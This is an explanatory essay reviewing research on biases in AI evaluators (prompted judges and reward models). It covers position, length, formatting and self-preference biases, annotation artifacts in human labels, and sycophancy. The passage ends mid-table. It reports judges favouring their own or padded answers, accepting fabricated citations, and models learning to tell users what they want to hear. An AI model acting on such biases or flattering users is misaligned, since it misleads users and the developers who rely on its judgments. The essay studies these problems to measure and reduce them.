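# Does fine-tuning AI evaluators on human preferences add bias or remove it?

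## The two kinds of evaluator and what counts as bias

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, using a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can complete a page but does not reliably answer questions, so developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In much of post-training, the model writes several answers to one request, people or another model rank or score them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A model that ranks or scores the answers is an evaluator, and the policy can learn its systematic mistakes.

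People did the ranking in the first projects of this sort and still do some of it, but they cannot keep up with a modern training run. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its models, describes reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) with 16 answers to each of 128 prompts at every step. That makes 2,048 answers, or 1,024 comparisons if each answer appears in one pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human comparison costs about $1.30, so a step would cost more than $1,300. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared answers from a single capable model and took 10.4 minutes per comparison on average. At that rate, a step would need nearly 180 hours of work.

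Labels from models are cheaper than human labels, and the price gap has grown. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human label cost $0.67 and a GPT-4 label $0.06. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a synthetic example costs one to two cents, including generating the conversation, which makes a human label roughly 70 to 130 times as expensive.

Developers can prompt a general language model to act as an evaluator, or they can train a model further on records of which answers won earlier comparisons. Researchers disagree about which is less biased. *RightDiff* (2026), which proposes a training method for evaluators, describes prompted models as prone to stylistic shortcuts because they follow no structured procedure. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, suspect that current fine-tuning practice encourages reliance on superficial cues. Feng and colleagues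 found that most of the specialised fine-tuning they examined made verdicts more consistent. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the standard of comparison, since an evaluator can be consistent with itself without agreeing with people.

### One pair, three evaluators

The usual training record is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better answer. Skywork, a developer that publishes evaluators for others to use, illustrates its models with an arithmetic problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more, and splits what she has equally among herself and her 2 siblings. How many does each person get? Answer 1 divides 9 apples among three people and gets 3. Answer 2 also reaches 9 but leaves Jane out, divides by two to get 4.5, and gives 4 per person as the result.

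A prompted judge is a general language model with no further training for judging. It receives an instruction to compare the answers, then the question and both answers, and it writes a verdict as ordinary text. In the apples example, it might write that answer 2 leaves out Jane and that answer 1 is better. The developer can change the criteria by rewording the instruction, without training the model.

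A fine-tuned judge also gives its verdict in words, but it has first been trained on examples of judging. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA report, was fine-tuned from a large Qwen3 model made by Alibaba. It reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, scores each for helpfulness, and then ranks them. In the apples example, it would discuss the missing third person, give answer 1 a high score and the other answer a low one, and rank answer 1 first. NVIDIA ran this judge on every pair of answers that the policy produced for a prompt, which means 120 comparisons for 16 answers.

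A reward model scores an answer without explaining the score. It is a language model with a small added output layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Each answer is scored separately, and the answer with the higher score is preferred. In one example, Skywork's larger reward model correctly ranks answer 1 above answer 2, with scores of 0.5625 and −8.5. Its smaller reward model ranks them the same way, with scores of 13.6875 and −9.1875.

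The literature has no settled names for these evaluators. *RightDiff* and NVIDIA use "generative reward model" to mean a fine-tuned judge. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for both prompted and fine-tuned judges, and calls the kind that outputs a single number "discriminative". It also lists an implicit kind, in which preference pairs adjust the policy directly, without a separate evaluator.

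### How labels become scores

Skywork's two reward models give the same correct answer 13.7 and 0.6, and this is no contradiction. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, supplies it:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability. In the apples example, the larger model's lead of about 9 implies a 99.99% probability that a labeller would choose answer 1. The smaller model's lead of about 23 implies roughly a one in nine billion chance that a labeller would choose answer 2. Such certainty is justified only if the evaluator is well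 calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

To fit the scores to labels, developers minimise a loss. For a pair in which the labeller chose answer w and rejected answer l, it is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

averaged over all pairs in the dataset. When the two scores are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The pull that a pair exerts on the scores is proportional to 1 − σ(r_w − r_l), the probability that the model still gives to the rejected answer. A pair that the model ranks against its label by 2 points therefore pulls about seven times as hard as one that it ranks correctly by the same margin.

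The formula has no term for quality. Suppose labellers often choose between two equally good answers, one with bullet points and one without, and pick the bulleted one 70% of the time. The average loss is then lowest when the bulleted answer scores higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because that gap corresponds to a 70% probability. The gap is the same whether the labellers found bullets clearer or were in a hurry.

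*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists the model's assumptions about human preferences: they are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), a single score for each response determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and they don't depend on who did the labelling. Real data often violate these assumptions. If one labeller puts accuracy above kindness and another does the reverse, a Bradley-Terry reward model treats their disagreement as inconsistency in a single labeller.

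### Bias, error and noise

Evaluators can go wrong for different reasons, and Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark around the distinction. They write a verdict as a function of the quality of the answers, attributes unrelated to the task (length, tone, layout), and the context of the judging. Judgment bias is a systematic shift in verdicts when the attributes or the context change but the quality does not. In their example, one answer states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the other opens with "After detailed examination of the decimal values" and concludes that 0.11 is greater. An evaluator is biased if it chooses the second answer because of its extra length.

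A judgment error is a wrong estimate of the quality itself, caused by missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an answer that says the square root of 36 is 7 "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". An evaluator that accepts this answer has failed to check the multiplication, and a plainer style would not have prevented the mistake. A researcher can't distinguish bias from error using a single verdict, and has to change only the irrelevant feature and see whether the verdict changes.

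Random noise is variation with no direction, as when an evaluator sees the same pair twice and picks answer 1 the first time and answer 2 the second. Banerjee and colleagues measured something close to this when they showed each pair to a Qwen judge 32 times, shuffling the order of the answers. On average, 92% of the judge's votes on helpfulness and 88% of its votes on summaries matched the majority for that pair. Two people who labelled 50 comparisons for each task agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. Human labels therefore seem noisier, but the two sets of figures do not measure quite the same thing. Two people may disagree because they want different things from an answer, and some of the judge's variation may be a bias towards the first or second position, which the shuffling made look random.

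Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. If people are evenly split between two models, an estimate of that split from 100 independent labels will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 10,000 labels by about half a point. An evaluator that adds 5 points to whichever model writes longer responses will add them at any sample size. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while data from models is "low-noise and high-bias".

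That rule needs some care. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) also treats human evaluation as unbiased, but only by definition, because it aims to estimate how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. When Feng and colleagues applied their consistency test to human evaluators on complex tasks, about a third of the verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. They also cite earlier evidence that people favour answers that match their own false beliefs. Whether that counts as bias depends on what the labels were supposed to record.

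### Three yardsticks

One possible standard is majority human preference, the answer that most people would choose. For some requests, there is almost no other standard. In *Lecture 8*, for example, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, a question that can't be settled by calculation.

Expert preference, the choice of people who know the subject, suits questions on which the public is easily misled, but it is not a single standard either. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Replies could range from an urgent warning about depression, diabetes or a brain tumour to reassurance that the user is healthy. The labeller's choice depends on whether they put accuracy, referral to a doctor or the patient's peace of mind first, and two good doctors could differ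 on that. *JudgeProfile* (2026) concludes that anyone who trains or tests a judge should specify which attributes take priority and how to resolve trade-offs between them.

Correctness can be checked when a calculation, a proof or a program's test can decide it, as with the apples. A preference label alone does not show whether an answer is correct. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong.

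The yardsticks can give opposite results for the same verdict. Consider two answers to the question of why the panes in old cathedral windows are often thicker at the bottom. A long answer with headings repeats the popular but false belief that glass is a very slow liquid and has sagged over the centuries. A two-line answer explains that the panes were uneven when they were made and that glaziers tended to set the thick edge at the bottom. Suppose seven in ten members of the public choose the long answer, every materials scientist chooses the short one, and the evaluator picks the long one. The verdict is right when measured against majority preference, and choosing the short answer would have counted as a mistake. Against expert preference or correctness, the verdict is wrong. It is a bias if the answer's length decided the verdict, and an error if the evaluator had absorbed the myth from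 its training text.

Which features count as irrelevant also depends on the standard used to judge the evaluator. If the aim is to predict what most people like, and most people like long answers, then the evaluator should take length into account. A reward model that perfectly reproduced the majority's choices would have no bias by that standard, but it would have all the majority's weaknesses if the standard were correctness.

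### Which preference training, and whose labels

Nearly all prompted judges, even those described as "off the shelf", have been trained with preference data. Researchers use finished assistants as judges because a raw pretrained model tends to ramble or repeat the prompt, and these assistants have usually been through preference training. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, went through constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers against written principles and its choices become preference data. Lambert adds that developers train the leading models extensively specifically for judging, since both the laboratories and their customers rely on it.

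Fine-tuned evaluators often start from the same kind of model as prompted judges. Skywork built its two reward models on the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA built its judge on a Qwen3 model that had already been through post-training. A comparison of a prompted judge with a fine-tuned one is therefore between two courses of preference training, or between one course and the same course plus more, rather than between preference training and none. A bias that appears in both may come from the training they share. A difference between them is evidence about fine-tuning only if they started from the same model, or at least from similar ones.

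Different training leaves models with different priorities. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models fine-tuned on human labels could closely match how people ranked competing principles in safety data. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used without further fine-tuning, differed significantly from the human ranking. Outsiders can't easily tell how much human labels shaped those general models, and Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

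The labels raise a similar difficulty, because a model fine-tuned on preferences need not have learned from people's preferences. Zhong and colleagues report that the first constitutional AI reward model combined human labels for helpfulness with a model's labels for harmlessness. NVIDIA trained its judge on human comparisons, votes by users of the public Arena website, and synthetic safety data. Models can also affect the data less obviously, when they are used to select examples. Skywork chose part of its collection of about 80,000 pairs by the scores of an existing reward model. For a safety dataset, it first trained a preliminary reward model and kept only the pairs whose labels matched that model's predictions, so the final model was not trained on pairs that might have corrected the preliminary one.

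Developers have good reasons to use preferences labelled by models. Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models on human or model-labelled preferences at equal cost, and human data did not produce better results at any budget where they tried both. On helpfulness, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, a budget at which they did not test synthetic data. A few hundred dollars of synthetic data had already brought most of the gain. On summaries, human data never matched the best synthetic result. However, the results were judged by a language model, which agreed with the two human annotators on 66% to 78% of comparisons. The annotators agreed with each other about as often, but the judge could still have favoured answers from models trained on another model's preferences.

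An evaluator trained on a model's labels can pick up that model's biases along with its judgment. If the evaluator favours long answers, this tendency may have come from the labelling model itself or from the human preferences that helped to train that model.

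## The systematic errors of a general model used as a judge

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) recounts that by 2024 researchers had found that prompted judges favour answers in one position, longer answers and their own writing. Tests on newer models show that position bias has become small on average, but that formatting, which had received little attention, has a large effect.

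### Order of presentation

The simplest test of position bias is to give the judge two identical answers, so that any preference must come from their order. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran this test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, so it could range from −1 to 1. No judge scored above 0.04. However, a judge can pass this test by declaring a tie whenever the answers are identical, so the result is weak evidence about how it treats answers that differ.

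A harder test is to swap the order of two different answers and check whether the judge still picks the same one. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its verdict in 87% of pairs, Gemma 4 in 84% and gpt-oss-120b in 80%. The order therefore determined 13% to 20% of the verdicts, a smaller share than Feng and colleagues found for people on complex tasks.

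These results are compatible with Soumik's. When a verdict changes after a swap, the judge has chosen the same position twice. If it chose the first position in half of these cases and the second in the other half, it has no overall preference for either position, and a developer who shuffles the order loses only some precision.

### Length and formatting

To separate length from quality, Soumik paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no facts. A judge that ignores padding should call a tie or slightly prefer the original. Llama scored +0.44 in favour of the longer version, Gemini Pro +0.40 and Gemini Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a net difference of six pairs, which could be chance. Soumik also cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of pairs.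 So Llama and the Gemini models can distinguish complete answers from truncated ones, but they also reward padding.

Formatting mattered more. Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. To check whether markdown was just easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Two annotators are weak evidence, but most of these judges seem to prefer markdown much more strongly than people do, and people's preference is slight at most.

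The formatting bias shrinks when one of the answers is wrong. Yin and colleagues added equations and step headings to wrong answers to maths problems and left the right answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer in 98% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 95% and Gemma 4 in 91%. These models are newer than Soumik's, which may explain part of the difference, but Soumik's judges also had only the formatting to go on. A formatting bias probably does most harm among answers of similar quality, and a policy that answers the same request 16 times will produce many similar answers.

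### The judge's own writing

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the rating each judge gave its own answers with the ratings other judges gave them. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests, GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did, while glm-4-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rated its own 90% higher.

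Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold answer quality fixed. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with other models' answers that had scored within a quarter of a point of them, judging each pair in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%. Yang and colleagues then subtracted a baseline from these shares, the rate at which the judge picked a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. That left +0.31 for LongCat and −0.23 for Claude. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured those of other models.

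Models that judged accurately were often still biased for or against their own answers. Of the thirteen that chose the better answer in at least 80% of clear-cut pairs, ten had a self-preference score above 0.08 or below −0.08.

The baseline counts every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer designated once, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict after a swap. It therefore adjusts for inconsistent verdicts but not for a consistent preference for certain features. A judge that favors bullet points and also writes them would get a positive score even if it didn't favor its own answers for being its own.

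In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by asking ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing prose. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Each model still had recognisable habits, and a simple classifier could identify the right model out of ten 51% of the time. Seven judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average advantage for a judge's own selections fell to 0.003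 points.

This fits the other results if self-preference comes mainly from a preference for a certain prose style. An average near zero can also hide large biases in individual judges. The scores that Yang and colleagues report average only about +0.02 across their 20 models because LongCat's and Claude's scores offset each other. Chae and colleagues also found that judges varied considerably.

### Labels that name the author

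Telling a judge whose work it is scoring has a clearer effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed the judges the same selections labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the other label, and it made no difference who had really made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the other model's.

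They repeated the test with 90 research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Authorship labels may matter less when a question has a correct answer. Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review earlier verdicts, most of them on questions of this kind, and told it the verdicts were either its own or another model's. Its results under the two labels never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points. Developers can usually avoid the problem by leaving authorship out of the prompt, but this is harder when a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own drafts, because the process identifies the author.

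### Where the habits come from

An older explanation of self-preference is that judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Post-training is known to make a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing, a post-trained judge would reward the lack of variety that post-training causes.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the base model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on preference pairs without a separate evaluator. OLMo-2 has a third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

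The models from every training stage wrote very short stories for ten prompts, and each judged 200 pairs of stories by the other model family. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave each judge an unfinished sentence, "The more creative response is Response", and compared the probabilities of A and B as the next word. A second version asked for the better story. They averaged the results over both orders of each pair. They measured a story's predictability by the probability another language model gave to each successive piece of its text, then estimated how a judge's choice changed with predictability at a fixed length.

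Post-training made the writing more predictable but hardly changed the judging. Measured with the other family's base model, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than the OLMo-2 base model's, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%. When asked which story was better, no trained judge showed an increase of even one percentage point in its preference for the predictable story, going by the central estimates. The data are consistent with increases of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already favored the predictable story by about 2.6 points, so at least some of the preference existed before post-training.

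Story length influenced the judges more after training. When they were asked which story was more creative, OLMo-2's coefficient for length rose from 0.005 in the base model to 0.108 in the final one, and Zephyr's rose from 0.121 to 0.202. When they were asked which story was better, OLMo-2 came to favour shorter stories more strongly, while Zephyr came to favour longer ones. Display order also had more influence after training when the question was about creativity. The average gap between a judge's probabilities in the two orders grew from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr.

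Supervised fine-tuning also contributed. About 70% of the growth in OLMo-2's length coefficient under the "creative" question came during this stage, before any preference training. For Zephyr, nearly 90% came during DPO. Supervised fine-tuning may itself pass on preferences indirectly if its example answers came from assistants that had undergone preference training.

The strangest result came from a competence check in which each judge compared a story with a copy of it whose words had been shuffled. The table shows the share of 60 pairs in which each judge preferred the intact story.

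| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 40% | 98% |

Both base models passed with either question, but every trained model failed when the question was about creativity. The OLMo-2 judges mostly answered A, regardless of which story was in that position. Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning chose the scrambled words 87% of the time and put almost all its probability on the two letters, so it was not just failing to answer. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", even if the text made no sense. The damage again appeared before DPO, which partly repaired it in Zephyr.

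The study tested only two small model families on ten story prompts, so it can't establish what happens in a frontier model that reasons before it answers. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, which makes a preference for predictable writing hard to distinguish from a preference for the work of more trained models. The researchers tried to build cleaner pairs from a single Zephyr model, but three of the eight less predictable stories they checked contained serious breaks in logic. The two human raters, who were the researchers, preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs, so a judge that did the same might be right.

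### What better prompts can fix

Developers can't usually retrain a commercial model, so they change the prompt or run the judge more than once. The standard remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts disagree. Soumik found that this raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, it lowered accuracy for all five judges, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o. Many of the verdicts it turned into ties had been correct. It also did little to reduce formatting bias, because an answer keeps its formatting when the order changes.

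Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. Soumik's most successful method on MT-Bench combined this reasoning with a scoring guide and showed the judge the answers in both orders. It raised agreement with people from 58% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71% for Gemini Flash, but it also slightly raised Claude's preference for markdown, to 0.73. A judge can agree with people more often overall and still keep a bias, so a developer has to check both agreement and bias. None of Soumik's methods reduced length bias in all the models.

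Yin and colleagues compared two other remedies, a warning in the prompt that names the bias and a second pass in which the judge criticises its first verdict and then decides again. They also tried an outside critic, a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect biased verdicts. In the first three tests below, the misleading feature is attached to the wrong answer, and the figures are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the right one. For the order test, they are the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the two answers swapped places.

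| Judge and test | Plain prompt | Warning | Second pass | Fine-tuned critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fabricated citations | 79% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra length | 94% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, formatting | 98% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, order | 87% | 86% | 92% | 82% |
| Gemma 4, fabricated citations | 51% | 75% | 66% | 62% |
| Gemma 4, extra length | 76% | 75% | 92% | 89% |
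| Gemma 4, formatting | 91% | 91% | 96% | 89% |
| Gemma 4, order | 84% | 86% | 88% | 60% |

Warnings helped most against fabricated citations and barely helped against length or formatting, where second passes did better. Across three judges and seven biases, a second pass improved on the plain prompt in 20 of 21 cases. It was weaker against fabricated citations because the critique often failed to recognise the bias. Claude would typically recognise that a citation was invented and the claim false, but still conclude that its first verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Of the 106 verdicts Claude had got wrong, the second pass corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62.

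The second pass works best when the developer already knows which bias to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude only to consider "any systematic bias", accuracy on the length test rose from 94.0% to 94.8%. It reached 98.6% when the prompt named the bias. The tests also mix bias with error. The citation test uses questions that invite common misconceptions, so a judge may pick the wrong answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge rather than because it is biased.

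The fine-tuned critic offers early evidence of how well specialised training works. It was trained on examples of four biases, including length and position. It helped with length bias but made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed. On the three biases not covered in its training, it made verdicts worse in five of nine cases. Yin and colleagues expect that it would do better if it were trained on those too.

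To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the answer that won on most of them. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. The reduction was 70% in LongCat but averaged less than 20% in the other three. Asking the judge to reason before choosing sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

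Combining several judges can also reduce their errors if their biases differ. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to move each judge's ratings towards those of the group, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. As they acknowledge, this method can preserve or even strengthen a bias that most of the judges share. A panel of Soumik's five judges, for example, would probably still favour markdown.

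### When the judge may not know enough

None of these remedies gives a judge knowledge it lacks. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task where lack of knowledge may be the main difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals in their benchmark, *TASTE*, so a preference for a particular model's writing could not decide the result. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident.

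The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree in 77%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the strongest models at other work. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so luck could explain their results. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, which makes it hard to tell which models judge better.

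The human standard is also uncertain, since the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion and filtering. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had used little reasoning and no web search. More effort might change the results for both the researchers and the models.

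Bias may also contribute. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one addressed it. Better instructions might correct that, but they would help less if the model can't foresee whether an experiment will work.

Models that do poorly at judging written proposals can still do well at other research tasks. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score. But the model saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, whereas a judge of written proposals has to decide without any results.

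## What human preference labels record besides quality

A preference label records which answer someone chose, but not why. The person may have checked the facts or may have liked the tone. An annotation artifact is a feature that predicts the label even though the dataset's designers did not want the label to reflect it. Training on these labels can teach an evaluator to rely on such features.

### How people produce the labels

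*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) treats writing prompts, generating answers and choosing between them as separate steps, and an artifact can enter at each one.

The choice of prompts matters because a feature that is useful in one conversation may be out of place in another. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points at equal length. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the topic was irrelevant to what users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The raters had good reason to mark down irrelevant material, but an evaluator trained on their choices might also penalise discussion of sustainability when a user asks about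 solar panels.

A label can only show a preference about something that differs between the answers. Community Alignment and PRISM, another dataset, both asked raters to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone, style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four answers at a time that reflected diverse values, so its answers differ more in topic and less in style.

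Instructions and working conditions affect which answer people choose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two common arrangements. For HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions by any criterion they like. Datasets labelled by specialists can leave the criteria just as open. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) notes that designers often feel that telling experts what to look for would be overstepping, and leave a reward model to infer the criteria from the experts' choices.

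Outsiders usually can't tell how carefully raters worked. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the available datasets often include timestamps but usually not time on task, workload or breaks. The researchers in Feng and colleagues' study spent ten minutes on a comparison, but few projects can spend that long. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, expect crowdworkers to take shortcuts, relying on what they can see at a glance, such as fluency, rather than checking facts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the early crowd labels as low in quality and notes that GPT-4 replaced human raters in two later datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar.

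### Length, citations and the problem of cause

A feature can predict the label because it accompanies better content. If someone asks how to appeal against a parking fine, the better answer may be longer because it gives the deadline and lists the documents to send. A rater who picks it is responding to its content, but in a simple analysis the choice would look like a preference for length.

Hou and colleagues studied length and citations in two sets of answers to scientific questions. SciArena contains 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA contains 169 by annotators from a pool of 31 with PhD-level expertise. In both, the raters could consult the cited sources. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead on a feature grew by one standard deviation, with the other measured features held constant.

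| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Variety of sources cited | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Citations that do not match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | not significant |

The two results for length differ widely, perhaps partly because of the set-up. Every ResearchQA comparison is between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them wrote answers that were both longer and better, a preference for quality would look like a preference for length. SciArena has 23 models, so Hou and colleagues could separate the general popularity of a model from the length of its answers.

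Some of the citation preferences are also easier to justify than others. Raters are sensible to penalise citations that are missing from the reference list, because a model may have invented them. A preference for varied sources is easy to defend too. The dislike of numerous citations is harder to interpret, since raters may find a crowded text unpleasant to read or may not want to check so many sources. Hou and colleagues present all of these as correlations.

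Statistical adjustment can only account for features that researchers have measured. A controlled test avoids this limit by changing one feature and keeping the rest of the answer the same, which produces a counterfactual pair. In Soumik's formatting test, which worked this way, the two human raters had at most a slight preference for markdown. Movva and colleagues found that markdown raised an answer's win rate by 19 points at equal length in the Chatbot Arena data, but the markdown answers in that data may also have better content or come from stronger models.

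A controlled test can establish that a feature such as headings causes people to prefer an answer, but not whether that preference is legitimate. A preference for headings is useful evidence of what users want, but it is an artifact if the label is supposed to show which answer is correct.

### Agreement with the user

Developers worry that human labels teach models sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from these comparisons. The statistical model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often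 as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues' analysis of the labels did not separate agreement with a user who is right, which is simply a correct answer, from agreement with a user who is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two in October 2026, using conversations from three datasets in which the user made a claim. Gemini 3 Flash classified each claim (as valid, invalid or contested, for example) and scored each answer from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which people chose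 the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
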